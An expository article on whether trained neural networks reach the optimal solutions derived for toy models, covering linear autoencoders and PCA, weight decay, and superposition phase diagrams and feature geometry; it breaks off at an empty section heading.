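# Optimality predictions from toy models and whether trained networks reach the predicted solutions

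## How a solution is derived and what it means to reach it

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, a program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For a large network, nobody can work out beforehand which weights training will produce. For some very small networks, called toy models, researchers can at least work out which weights would be best. They derive that solution on paper, train real networks on the same problem, and compare the two.

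Researchers often explain a structure inside a trained network by showing that it is the best solution to the training problem. Training may not reach that solution, so they also need to check whether it does, which is possible in toy models.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list what defines a training run: an architecture (the formula that turns inputs and weights into outputs), data, a quantity to minimise, and a rule for updating the weights from some starting values. All of these can be inspected. They attribute the difficulty to the complexity of how the parts interact.

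The loss is a single number that measures the network's error on the data, such as the average squared distance between its output and the correct output. Many set-ups add a penalty, most often weight decay, which grows with the size of the weights. Training minimises the objective, which is the loss plus any penalty.

It helps to picture a landscape. Each setting of the weights is a place on the map, and the objective is the height of the ground there. Gradient descent starts somewhere, computes the gradient (the direction of steepest ascent) and takes a small step the opposite way:

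new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The starting weights are usually random. A number called the seed determines them and the run's other random choices, so a run with a different seed starts from different weights and may end at a different solution.

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, so a training run that is exactly there never moves. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. A local minimum has lower loss than all nearby points, but the loss may be lower still elsewhere, and a run that settles in a shallow local minimum stays there. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, so a small push is normally enough to get a run moving again.

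To derive an optimum, a researcher fixes the constraint set (architecture, width, data distribution, allowed weights) and then proves that no allowed weights give a lower objective value. When researchers cannot prove this, they usually list plausible solutions, called the candidate set, and pick the best one, which is the optimum only if the list includes an optimal solution.

### The linear autoencoder

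The simplest case with a complete answer is the linear autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a linear one, each layer only multiplies its input by a weight matrix. An encoder W₁ turns n input numbers into k hidden numbers, with k smaller than n, and a decoder W₂ turns those back into n numbers. The loss is the average of ‖x − W₂W₁x‖² over the data. Because k is smaller than n, the network generally has to discard some information, and the problem is to choose what to keep.

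Long before neural networks, statisticians used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. These principal directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance along it.

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the two problems have the same solution when the eigenvalues are positive and distinct. At the minimum, the network projects the data onto the top k principal directions. Every other critical point is a saddle. In the proof, each critical point corresponds to a choice of principal directions to keep, and its loss is the total variance minus the eigenvalues of those directions. Keeping the directions with the largest eigenvalues therefore minimizes the loss.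 If a network keeps a weaker direction and omits a stronger one, tilting the weaker direction towards the stronger one lowers the loss, however small the tilt, so the point cannot be a local minimum.

Saddles can be very numerous all the same. For a network with 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and 16 outputs, *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) gives a count of one minimum and 2,516 saddles. That is the number of ways to choose at most four directions out of sixteen, less the one right choice. (The count treats weights that compute the same function as one point.)

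### An example with four weights

Take two inputs and one hidden unit, which makes two encoder weights and two decoder weights. Let the data be four points: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). They spread widely along the diagonal, where the variance is 4, and narrowly along the anti-diagonal, where it is 1. The total variance is 5. There are three critical points, up to rescaling:

| Encoder | Decoder | What the network reproduces | Loss | Type |
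|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | the diagonal part of the input | 5 − 4 = 1 | global minimum |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | the anti-diagonal part | 5 − 1 = 4 | saddle |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | nothing | 5 | saddle |

In the first row, the input (2, 2) gives a hidden value of 2 and is reconstructed as (2, 2), with no error. The input (1, −1) gives a hidden value of 0 and is reconstructed as (0, 0), a squared error of 2. Two points have no error and two have an error of 2, so the average is 1. The anti-diagonal solution is a saddle point, and turning its direction 10 degrees towards the diagonal lowers the loss from 4 to 3.91.

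Suppose training starts with the encoder and the decoder both at (0.1, 0), where the loss is 4.95, and uses a step size of 0.1. One step takes both to roughly (0.15, 0.03) and the loss to 4.86. While the weights are small, each step multiplies their diagonal part by about 1.8 and their anti-diagonal part by about 1.2, so the diagonal part soon becomes much larger. After seven steps the loss is within 0.02 of 1. Simon and colleagues recount the same pattern in larger linear networks, which learn the strongest components of the task first and the weaker ones later.

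A run can still fail if the encoder and decoder both start exactly on the anti-diagonal. Every gradient then points along the anti-diagonal too, so the weights never leave it and the loss can't fall below 4. But a random start lands exactly on that line with probability zero.

Baldi and Hornik had no proof that such failures are always this rare. They noted that descent could in principle get stuck at a saddle, but their simulations suggested this was unlikely. In a separate paper on linear networks, Baldi was more cautious because the saddles with the lowest loss are also the hardest to leave, as fewer directions lead down from them. Much later, Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021) proved in *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* that, with suitably small steps, gradient descent on a two-layer linear network reaches a global minimum from almost every starting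 point. Exceptions exist, but an ordinary random start has zero probability of landing on one.

### Three questions to keep apart

The linear autoencoder is a case where everything works. To see what "everything" includes, it helps to ask three things of any derived optimum:

- Is it really the optimum, or only the best of the solutions someone thought to compare?
- Which objective is it the optimum of, and is that the objective the training run minimised?
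- How often does training get there?

If a trained network reaches a lower loss than the derived optimum under the same objective and constraints, the derived value is not the true minimum. Suppose an analyst of the four-weight network had considered only two candidates, passing the first input through unchanged or passing the second. Both have a loss of 2.5, so the analyst would conclude that 2.5 is the optimum, and the first trained network to reach a loss of 1 would refute it. Smaller discrepancies occur when the derivation is approximate. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) predicted the lowest loss of a nonlinear toy network with an approximation meant for very large systems, and in part of the range the trained networks had a slightly lower loss than predicted. The paper attributes the gap to the finite size of the networks. That explanation is reasonable, but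 it means the predicted loss is not the exact minimum for the networks that were trained.

Mistakes about the objective are easier to miss, since the derivation itself may be flawless. With weight decay added to the example, training minimises the loss plus the sum of the squared weights. The best network still keeps the diagonal but shrinks what it reproduces, so (2, 2) comes back as (1.5, 1.5) and the loss on the data rises from 1 to 1.25. Someone who had derived the optimum of the loss alone would see a gap of 0.25 and might blame the training, even though it had fully minimised the objective it was given. Without the penalty, the minima form continuous curves, because multiplying the encoder by any nonzero number and dividing the decoder by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The penalty leaves only two isolated minima, which differ in sign. If the penalty is made more than four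 times as strong, the best network has all its weights at zero.

In a linear autoencoder with several hidden units, one can insert any invertible matrix after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder without affecting the output. Minimising the loss alone therefore determines only the space that the principal directions span together, not the individual directions. Yet a 2018 paper by Plaut contained a theorem, with supporting experiments, that a standard matrix decomposition recovers the individual directions from a trained decoder. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) report that this surprised them until they found weight decay in the code, which meant that the experiments had minimised a different objective from the one in the theorem. They then proved that the result does hold for the penalised objective. Plaut's theorem was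 withdrawn after they got in touch.

A network can be slow to reach a predicted optimum even when the prediction is correct. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each hidden unit its own penalty strength. They proved that at the optimum every hidden unit carries one principal direction, in order, and that all local minima are global. In training, the network quickly finds the space spanned by these directions, and the reconstruction error drops. It then has to rotate its hidden units into line with the individual directions, which is slow because the loss is almost flat along the rotation and steep in other directions. This problem generally gets worse with more hidden units. On synthetic data with 1,000 inputs, the larger networks had not come even moderately close to alignment after 50,000 passes through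 the data.

In the study by Bao and colleagues, the slow stage of training barely changes the loss, so weights can look quite unlike the derived optimum even when the loss gap is tiny. The networks reached alignment much faster when the researchers added a term to the update rule that rotates the hidden units directly. The hit rate, the share of runs that end at the derived optimum, therefore depends on the training method and time budget as much as on the loss landscape. The theorem of Nguegnang and colleagues concerns where training ends up if it runs forever and does not address speed.

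Depth complicates the analysis further. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth, but that networks with more than two layers can have "bad" saddles, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. For three or more layers, Nguegnang and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that gradient descent almost always reaches the global minimum. Nonlinear networks are harder still to analyse. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that stores more input features than it has hidden dimensions. Without the nonlinearity, the problem reduces to principal component analysis. With it, they found many kinds of critical point, and training runs in which the loss stays on plateaus before suddenly dropping.

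### From a match to an explanation

Researchers derive the optimal solution and compare trained networks with it mostly because a match looks like an explanation. In real networks, a single hidden unit sometimes responds to one recognisable feature of the input and sometimes to several unrelated ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built toy models to find out when each happens and why. If the lowest loss requires a certain arrangement, and trained networks have that arrangement, the question seems answered for every network trained on the same problem.

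The inference from "this structure minimises the loss" to "this structure is there because it minimises the loss" needs testing. Biologists make a similar inference when they explain an animal's trait as the best available solution to a problem the animal faces. Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, draws on that parallel in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). She argues that a structure in a finished network may be left over from an earlier stage of training, or be a side effect with no function, and that someone who looks only at the finished network can easily invent a pleasing story about its purpose. "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", she told Quanta Magazine (2025). Stochastic gradient descent is the version of gradient descent that estimates each step from a sample of the data. Biderman, Khan and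 colleagues (2026), in *Position*, hold that most work on the inner mechanisms of networks establishes what a model computes but not why training produced that computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise describes most such research as treating the trained model as static.

The four-weight network shows how the step can go wrong even when the match is perfect. When it is trained from a small start such as (0.1, 0) for both parts, the encoder and decoder end up almost equal in length. Weight decay would explain this, because Kunin and colleagues proved that encoder and decoder mirror each other at every critical point of the penalised objective. But the lengths also come out nearly equal without weight decay, when making them equal does nothing to lower the loss. In that case the cause is the starting point. With very small steps, gradient descent on the plain loss nearly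 preserves the difference between the squared lengths of encoder and decoder, so weights that start equal in length stay nearly equal.

Changing the starting point distinguishes the two causes. If the encoder starts at (2, 0) and the decoder at zero, their lengths still become equal with weight decay. Without it, the encoder ends with a length of about 2.06 and the decoder with about 0.49, at exactly the same minimal loss.

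The network ends on the diagonal because that direction minimises the loss, and not only because it grows fastest from small weights. Runs that begin right beside the anti-diagonal saddle, where the weak direction has every advantage, almost always end on the diagonal too. Minimising the loss does not explain the equal lengths in the run without weight decay, however, and one could not discover this difference from the finished weights alone.

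## When a toy network stores a feature: predicted and observed phase diagrams

A linear autoencoder with m hidden units can keep at most m directions of its data. Elhage and colleagues found that adding one nonlinear step at the output lets the network store more than m features. Whether storing the extra features lowers the loss depends on how often the features occur and how much each one matters. For the smallest networks, they calculated by hand where the best solution changes. They plotted the result as a phase diagram, which shows which solution is best under which conditions, and set it beside a diagram made from trained networks.

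### The model and its loss

The input is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is random and uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The network has a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, and a list of biases b. It computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

This is an autoencoder with W as the encoder and its transpose Wᵀ as the decoder, followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the vector that represents feature i in the hidden space. The network stores the feature if the length of Wᵢ is close to one, and does not store it if the length is close to zero.

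The loss is the average over inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ is a fixed number that makes errors on some features more costly than errors on others.

In a network with two features, one hidden dimension, W = (1, −1) and zero biases, the input (0.8, 0) gives a hidden value of 0.8, which Wᵀ expands to (0.8, −0.8). ReLU changes the −0.8 to 0, so the output matches the input. The network also reconstructs (0, 0.8) exactly. It makes errors only when both features are active. For example, (0.8, 0.3) gives a hidden value of 0.5 and an output of (0.5, 0), so each feature is off by 0.3.

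For a linear version of the network, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks and write the loss, roughly, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. They call the first part feature benefit, since it shrinks as the network stores more features. The second part is interference, which grows when directions overlap. In the linear network, interference costs so much that storing more than m features never pays.

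With ReLU, the balance changes. If a single feature is active with value 1, the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap now adds nothing to the loss, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. Such interference increases the loss only when several features are active at once, which seldom happens if p is small.

Trained networks behave as predicted. One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, and each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before it. The linear network stored the five most important features at every sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when all features were always active. As the features became rarer, it stored additional ones, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. The less important features entered superposition first and the most important ones last.

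### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one hidden dimension, the costs are easy to calculate. Give the more important feature an importance of 1 and the other an importance of r, which is at most 1. Elhage and colleagues compare three arrangements, which they call the natural ones, and put the closed-form losses in an accompanying notebook. With the simplest choice of biases, the costs are:

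| Arrangement | Weights | Biases | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop the less important feature | (1, 0) | (0, p/2) | r(p/3 − p²/4) |
| drop the more important feature | (0, 1) | (p/2, 0) | p/3 − p²/4 |
| store both as opposites (antipodal) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1 + r)p²/6 |

When the network drops a feature, its best output is that feature's average, p/2. The remaining error is the variance, p/3 − p²/4, where p/3 is the feature's average square. The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, which has probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller of the two values, and the square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6.

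The antipodal pair beats dropping the less important feature when (1 + r)p²/6 is less than r(p/3 − p²/4), which simplifies to

p < 4r/(2 + 5r)

For equally important features, the boundary is at p = 0.57. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the boundary is at p = 0.16, because pairing them now puts the more important feature at risk in order to store the less important one.

For the trained diagram, Elhage and colleagues varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, with the first fixed at 1, and the activation probability from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst, and averaged the rest. They coloured each point by the length of the second feature's direction and its overlap with the first. The trained and theoretical diagrams have the same three regions: the network does not store the second feature, gives it the whole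 dimension, or stores both features in superposition. In both diagrams, superposition requires sparse inputs, and the changes between regions look abrupt.

The jump in the theoretical diagram occurs because two loss curves cross. At equal importance and p = 0.57, the slope of the lowest loss changes from 0.38 to 0.05, which physicists call a first-order transition.

However, the derived boundary depends on which candidates are compared, and when the features are equally important, the candidate set omits a better solution. At p = 0.6, the table gives a loss of 0.110 for dropping a feature and 0.120 for the antipodal pair, so dropping a feature appears better. But when both features are active, both of the pair's outputs are too low, and a small positive bias corrects part of that error. A bias of 0.13 on each output reduces the pair's loss to 0.104, below the 0.110 for dropping a feature.

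For two equally important features, dropping one is never optimal unless p is exactly 1. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −e), for small e, gives the second output a little information about its own feature, which lowers the loss by e²V, where V = p/3 − p²/4. The change also adds noise from the second feature to the first output. Without ReLU, and with the best bias, that noise would raise the loss by exactly e²V. But ReLU removes part of the noise whenever the first feature is inactive, so the total loss falls. The improvement can be tiny. At p = 0.65, weights of ±0.89 with biases of 0.2 give a loss of 0.109, compared with 0.111 for dropping a feature.

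When the importances differ a lot, the three-candidate diagram is much more reliable. At r = 0.1 and p = 0.16, dropping the weaker feature is a local minimum, so the best solution can jump between arrangements. The corrections to the antipodal loss are also smaller there, because they shrink as the inputs become sparser. The agreement between the two diagrams therefore supports the broad claim that features share a dimension when they are rare but not when they are frequent, more than it supports the exact boundary.

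*Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (Gerraty, 2023) removes the biases, gives both features the same importance, and presents the exact loss landscape, which has a first-order transition. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, because the network can no longer output the average. Two equal positive weights of 0.71 give a lower loss, p/3 − p²/4. This loss crosses that of the antipodal pair, with the pair's best equal and opposite weights, at p ≈ 0.58. The boundary is almost where it was with biases, but the solution on one side of it is different.

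### Three features in two dimensions

For three features and two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues vary the importance of the third feature and compare four arrangements. The network can ignore the third feature or ignore one of the other two. It can represent the third feature and one of the others as opposite directions in one dimension, and give the remaining feature its own dimension. Or it can represent the first two as opposites and give the third its own dimension. Again the trained and theoretical diagrams both have distinct regions, which they take as evidence of a real phase change.

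They say they left out a fifth possibility, in which all three features share the plane. For equal features, the three directions form a triangle, 120 degrees apart, and every overlap is −1/2. Like the antipodal pair, this arrangement reproduces any single active feature perfectly.

To see whether the omission matters, we can compare the losses for equally important features, unit-length directions, zero biases and very small p. In the triangle, any two features add an average loss of 1/8 when both are active, and there are three such pairs, so the total loss is about 0.375p². In an antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension, only one pair of features can interfere. It adds an average loss of 1/3 when both are active, so the total is about 0.333p², which is lower than the triangle's.

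Leaving out the triangle is therefore harmless in that corner of the diagram. The result also conflicts with a remark elsewhere in the paper that an equilateral triangle is optimal for three equally important and equally sparse features, because with these inputs it is not optimal when p is small. For denser inputs or unequal importances, the diagram can't show whether the triangle would beat the four candidates, because it wasn't compared with them.

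### Ten thousand features

Comparing arrangements one by one soon becomes impossible as the network grows. Guo and colleagues instead look for a statistical description that becomes more accurate in larger networks. They use the same formula for the network, with equally important features and active values between 0 and 2. Most of their experiments have n = 10,000 features. They write E for the average number of active features in an input, so p = E/n.

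With E = 50, the features in networks of small width m split into two groups, even though all 10,000 are statistically identical. The directions in one group have lengths of order one, and those in the other have lengths near zero. As the width increases, the fraction of features stored rises until the network stores all of them with nearly equal lengths. The paper calls these two regimes partial and full representation. The transition between them is continuous, unlike the jumps in the two-feature diagram.

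Superposition is present on both sides of the transition. When features are rare, a network that stores exactly m features, each in its own dimension, can always improve by adding one more as the opposite of an existing feature, because the benefit is proportional to p and the added loss from collisions is proportional to p². The width determines how much superposition is optimal.

To predict that, Guo and colleagues assume that r features have directions of equal length and equal biases, and that the other n − r have no direction at all. Each dropped feature adds its variance to the loss, as in the two-feature case, regardless of the network's width. Each stored feature receives crosstalk, the sum of small contributions from all the other active features. Because there are many contributions, they replace the sum with a random number drawn from a bell curve. They set the curve's width using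 the smallest average squared overlap that r directions in m dimensions can have. When r is much larger than m, this is almost the same as the average for randomly chosen directions, so they call the method a random-projection approximation. They then find the length, bias and r that minimise the total loss.

If the best r is smaller than n, the prediction is partial representation. For large, sparse systems, the best r reaches n at a critical width of order

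E log(n/E)

For the distribution of values in these experiments, the leading formula has a constant of 1 and gives a width of about 265 for E = 50 and n = 10,000. In its comparisons at this setting, the paper counts widths of 350 and above as full representation. A difference of this size is unsurprising because the formula is meant for the limit of very large systems. The full numerical approximation closely matches the trained networks. When the researchers varied E and rescaled the width by the formula, the transition points lined up.

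The critical width is twice the width at which storing a feature and dropping it give the same loss on that feature alone. Storing the feature also adds crosstalk to all the other stored features, which accounts for half of the added loss.

The two-group split is an input to the theory, taken from observations of trained networks. The number of stored features, the critical width and the loss come out of the minimisation, so their agreement with the trained networks is a better test of the theory.

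The split cannot be left over from the start of training, because every direction began with length one and the networks with partial representation must have shrunk thousands of them. This starting point gives a weaker test at large widths, where the networks began and ended with all features stored, so starting from short directions would be more informative. Repeated runs with ten seeds at several settings gave almost the same loss and the same stored fraction.

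Trained networks reach a slightly lower loss than predicted in the full-representation phase, and Guo and colleagues found out why. They measured the overlaps in a variant where all directions must have the same length, which behaves almost identically in this phase, and used them to reconstruct the actual distribution of the crosstalk. As the width grows relative to n, this distribution becomes lopsided, with fewer large positive values than a bell curve with the same spread. For an inactive feature, ReLU removes negative crosstalk, and only large positive values get past the negative bias and cause an error, so the bell curve overestimates the loss. When the researchers put the reconstructed distribution into their formula, the result matched the trained loss.

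The trained networks also differ slightly from the prediction in the other direction. The best bias for a dropped feature is its average value, as in the two-feature table. In the trained networks these biases usually ended up negative, so the output was always zero. The gradient on such a bias is also zero, so gradient descent cannot correct it. At E = 50, this adds about 0.4 percent to the loss from dropping a feature. The networks therefore reach neither the derived solution nor the exact minimum.

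The approximation is less accurate when some features are more frequent than others. Guo and colleagues made feature frequency fall as a power of rank. Networks then needed a larger width to store every feature, as predicted, but their loss was also lower, which the leading formula does not predict. An extension of the theory explains the direction of the change by giving more frequent features more room and less crosstalk, but it overestimates the size of these adjustments.

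### How weight decay changes the regime

Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their networks minimised the same quantity as in the theory. In one set of experiments in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied the decay strength from 1 to −1, where a negative value pulls each direction towards length one instead of zero. They used 1,000 features with frequencies inversely proportional to rank, and widths from 10 to 100.

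With large positive weight decay, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions, mostly the frequent ones. With small or negative weight decay, they stored nearly all 1,000. The paper calls these regimes weak and strong superposition. The data and architecture were the same in both, so a phase diagram with only sparsity and importance on its axes omits weight decay, which can determine how many features a network stores.

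Decay removes rare features first because storing a rare feature lowers the loss only a little, while a direction of length one incurs the full penalty however rare the feature is. At the same width, the networks with stronger superposition had lower loss on the data. As in the four-weight example, the optimum of the plain loss is therefore the wrong comparison for a network trained with strong decay.

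Adding a penalty to the derivation would still not reproduce these experiments exactly, because Liu and colleagues used AdamW. This optimiser rescales the gradient of each weight but applies weight decay separately, so training does not follow the gradient of the loss plus a fixed penalty.

The regime also determines how the loss falls with width. In weak superposition, most of the loss comes from features the network does not store, so it depends on how quickly feature frequencies decline. Overlaps between features cause most of the loss in strong superposition, where it is roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues measured a similar trend in four families of language models, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature. The width-dependent part of the loss fell as m^−0.91. They note that language models reach strong superposition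 without negative decay, but they did not study why.

### What closeness to the Welch bound shows

Directions that outnumber the dimensions have to overlap, and the Welch bound gives the least overlap possible. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between different directions is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps among the most strongly stored features in their toy networks match this value well. Such a match may not mean that training has found an excellent arrangement.

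Random directions also come close to the bound. Their average squared overlap is 1/m, which is only 1 percent above the bound for 10,000 features in 100 dimensions. We would therefore also expect random directions to produce the 1/m trend that Liu and colleagues report for overlaps in language models. Their toy networks provide somewhat better evidence, since the overlaps there are also more even in size than at random initialization.

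The comparison becomes informative when the width is a larger share of n. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, random directions are 11 percent above the bound. The equal-length networks of Guo and colleagues reached the bound through training, whereas networks with frozen random directions stayed at 1/m.

But an arrangement can reach the bound without minimising the loss. Four features in two dimensions can be arranged with two pointing in the positive direction along each axis, or as two antipodal pairs, with one feature on each positive and negative half-axis. Both arrangements have an average squared overlap of 1/3, which equals the bound. The antipodal arrangement lets a ReLU network perfectly reproduce any feature that is active alone, whereas with duplicates the network cannot distinguish the two features that share a direction. Squaring the overlap removes its sign, which determines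 whether the network can separate the features in each pair.

With three features in two dimensions, using the bound even leads to the wrong arrangement. The triangle reaches the bound, with an average squared overlap of 1/4. An antipodal pair plus a third feature in its own dimension averages 1/3, but has a lower loss when the features are rare and equally important.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make the general case with a slightly different measure. They calculate the crosstalk that remains when a given set of directions is read with the best linear readout, and divide it by the bound. They prove that this ratio is 1 exactly when all features have an equal share of the available dimensions. Seven sets of random directions had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio near 1 is not evidence of learning.

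They then measured 40 weight matrices from released models, including 24 from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a language model's activations into a larger number of rarely active features. All 40 were further from the bound than random directions, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. To check whether the procedure for fitting the autoencoders was responsible, Borobia and colleagues looked at sparse autoencoders that another group had trained in the same way on a model with random weights. These autoencoders had ratios from 1.0038 to 1.0065, lower than those for the trained model in all ten layers, so in this case learning was associated with a greater distance from the bound.

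Borobia and colleagues also trained small networks with twice as many features as dimensions, on a different task from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Training on squared error left the directions 19 to 32 times above the bound. Training on the fourth power of the error brought them almost exactly to the bound, but random directions were also within 2 percent of it at width 50. The trained and random directions differed more on a more practical measure, the number of features that can be active at once before a linear rule must fail for some feature. At width 50 the limit was four for the trained networks and three for random directions, and at width 400 it was ten and eight.

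## Polygons and polytopes: predicted feature arrangements and where training stops

An average over thousands of overlaps doesn't show how individual features are arranged. With only a few features in two or three dimensions, one can draw the arrangement and sometimes calculate its loss exactly.

### Features as repelling charges

In the Thomson problem, a physicist places a fixed number of electrons on a sphere so that the energy of their mutual repulsion is as low as possible. Two electrons settle at opposite poles, three form an equilateral triangle around the equator, and four form a tetrahedron. Elhage and colleagues noticed that the loss of their toy network turns into a similar problem when only one feature is active at a time. Suppose all features are equally important, the stored ones have directions of length one, and the biases are zero. The feature benefit is then constant, and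 for active values of 1 the interference is

Σ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

over all pairs of different stored features. The directions are points on a sphere, and the sum takes the place of the energy.

Unlike electrical repulsion, this energy is zero when two directions are at least 90 degrees apart. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be at least 90 degrees from one another, and m antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes reach this limit. With fewer than 2m features, several arrangements can tie at zero energy. For example, three features in two dimensions can form a triangle, or an antipodal pair with the third feature perpendicular to it. Only inputs with two or more active features break the tie.

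With more than 2m features, some overlaps must be positive. Trained networks then have negative biases, and their feature directions are longer than one to make up for the amount the bias subtracts from the wanted signal.

### Feature dimensionality

To see which arrangements form in a larger network, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of a feature, meaning the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

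Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. In an antipodal pair, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each feature has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

They trained networks with 400 equally important, equally sparse features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities did not spread evenly between 0 and 1. Apart from features that the network had dropped, they clustered at these values:

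| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Antipodal pairs were the most persistent. Over a wide range of sparsities, the networks stored almost exactly two features per dimension.

Some solutions of the Thomson problem are missing from the table because they split into smaller ones. Five electrons form a triangle around the equator with one at each pole. In the matching arrangement of features, the three in the triangle have D = 2/3 and the two at the poles have D = 1/2, whereas sharing the three dimensions equally would give each D = 3/5. The values differ because the poles are at right angles to the triangle and don't interfere with it. Mathematicians call such a combination of shapes in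 perpendicular subspaces a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggest that tegum products could explain why shapes from two and three dimensions turn up in a 30-dimensional space. Splitting the space this way also limits how many features can interfere with each other at once.

The triangles have a lower loss than a pair plus a single feature when features are dense, but a higher loss when features are very rare. If three features are always active, both arrangements can use shorter directions and positive biases to match, before ReLU, the loss of 1/12 from dropping one feature. Some of the triangle's outputs are then negative, and ReLU moves them closer to the correct value. The pair's outputs never fall below zero, so ReLU doesn't reduce its loss.

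Nobody has derived the lowest possible loss for 400 features in 30 dimensions, so the clusters show only where training stops. The Thomson problem makes it plausible that they are optimal but does not prove it.

### Five features in a plane

For five features in two dimensions, each active with probability 0.05, Elhage and colleagues directly compared the losses of two arrangements: a pentagon, and two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped. When all five features were alike, the best network they found arranged them in a regular pentagon. They then varied how often one feature was active. The other four directions moved away from it as it became more frequent and toward it as it became rarer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution jumped to the two antipodal pairs, without the rare feature.

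As in the two-feature diagram, the jump occurs where the loss curves of two arrangements cross. Training often ended on the higher curve because gradient descent has difficulty moving from one arrangement to the other. The problem was much worse with two hidden dimensions than with three. Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss, so the clean jump describes only those runs. They used the other runs to trace each curve past the crossing, where its arrangement no longer has the lowest loss.

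### The exact loss with one active feature

Chen and colleagues studied the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In this limit they could work out the average over inputs by hand and write the loss as an explicit formula in the weights and biases.

The general formula has many cases, but it becomes short for a regular polygon with five, six or seven corners and no dropped features. Let l be the length of each direction, b the negative bias, and w the overlap between neighbours, which is l² times the cosine of the angle between them. The loss is one third of

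2(w + b)³/w + (1 − l²)² − 3(1 − l²)b + 3b² + b³/l⁴ + b³/l²

The first term is the signal that leaks into the two neighbours. The remaining terms are the error on the active feature. The gradient is zero at l = 1.17 and b = −0.28 for the pentagon, and at l = 1.32 and b = −0.62 for the hexagon. The hexagon's features are closer together, so it needs a more negative bias to suppress the leak and longer directions to compensate for that bias.

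Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points in two dimensions, including when the network drops some of the features. For six features, the main ones are:

| Arrangement | Features stored | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| square (two antipodal pairs) | 4 | 0.11111 |
| pentagon | 5 | 0.06874 |
| pentagon, positive bias on the sixth output | 5 | 0.06180 |
| hexagon | 6 | 0.04819 |

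Most of the pentagon's loss comes from the dropped feature. This feature is active in one input out of six, and its average square when active is 1/3, so it contributes 0.0556. Setting its bias to 1/12, its average value over all inputs, lowers the loss by 1/144 and gives the third row. The hexagon has the lowest loss of the 18 families of critical points that Chen and colleagues list for this network. Their list is incomplete, so this does not prove that the hexagon is the global minimum.

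The same calculation shows how strongly the switch from pentagon to pairs depends on sparsity. With five features and one active at a time, the pentagon has an average loss of 0.0158, whichever feature is active. Two pairs have no loss unless the dropped feature is active, when their loss is 1/3. Two pairs are therefore better only if the dropped feature is at least five times rarer than the others. Elhage and colleagues found the switch at 2.5 times because, at an activation probability of 0.05, features are still active together often enough to raise the loss of the more crowded pentagon.

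### Loss against volume

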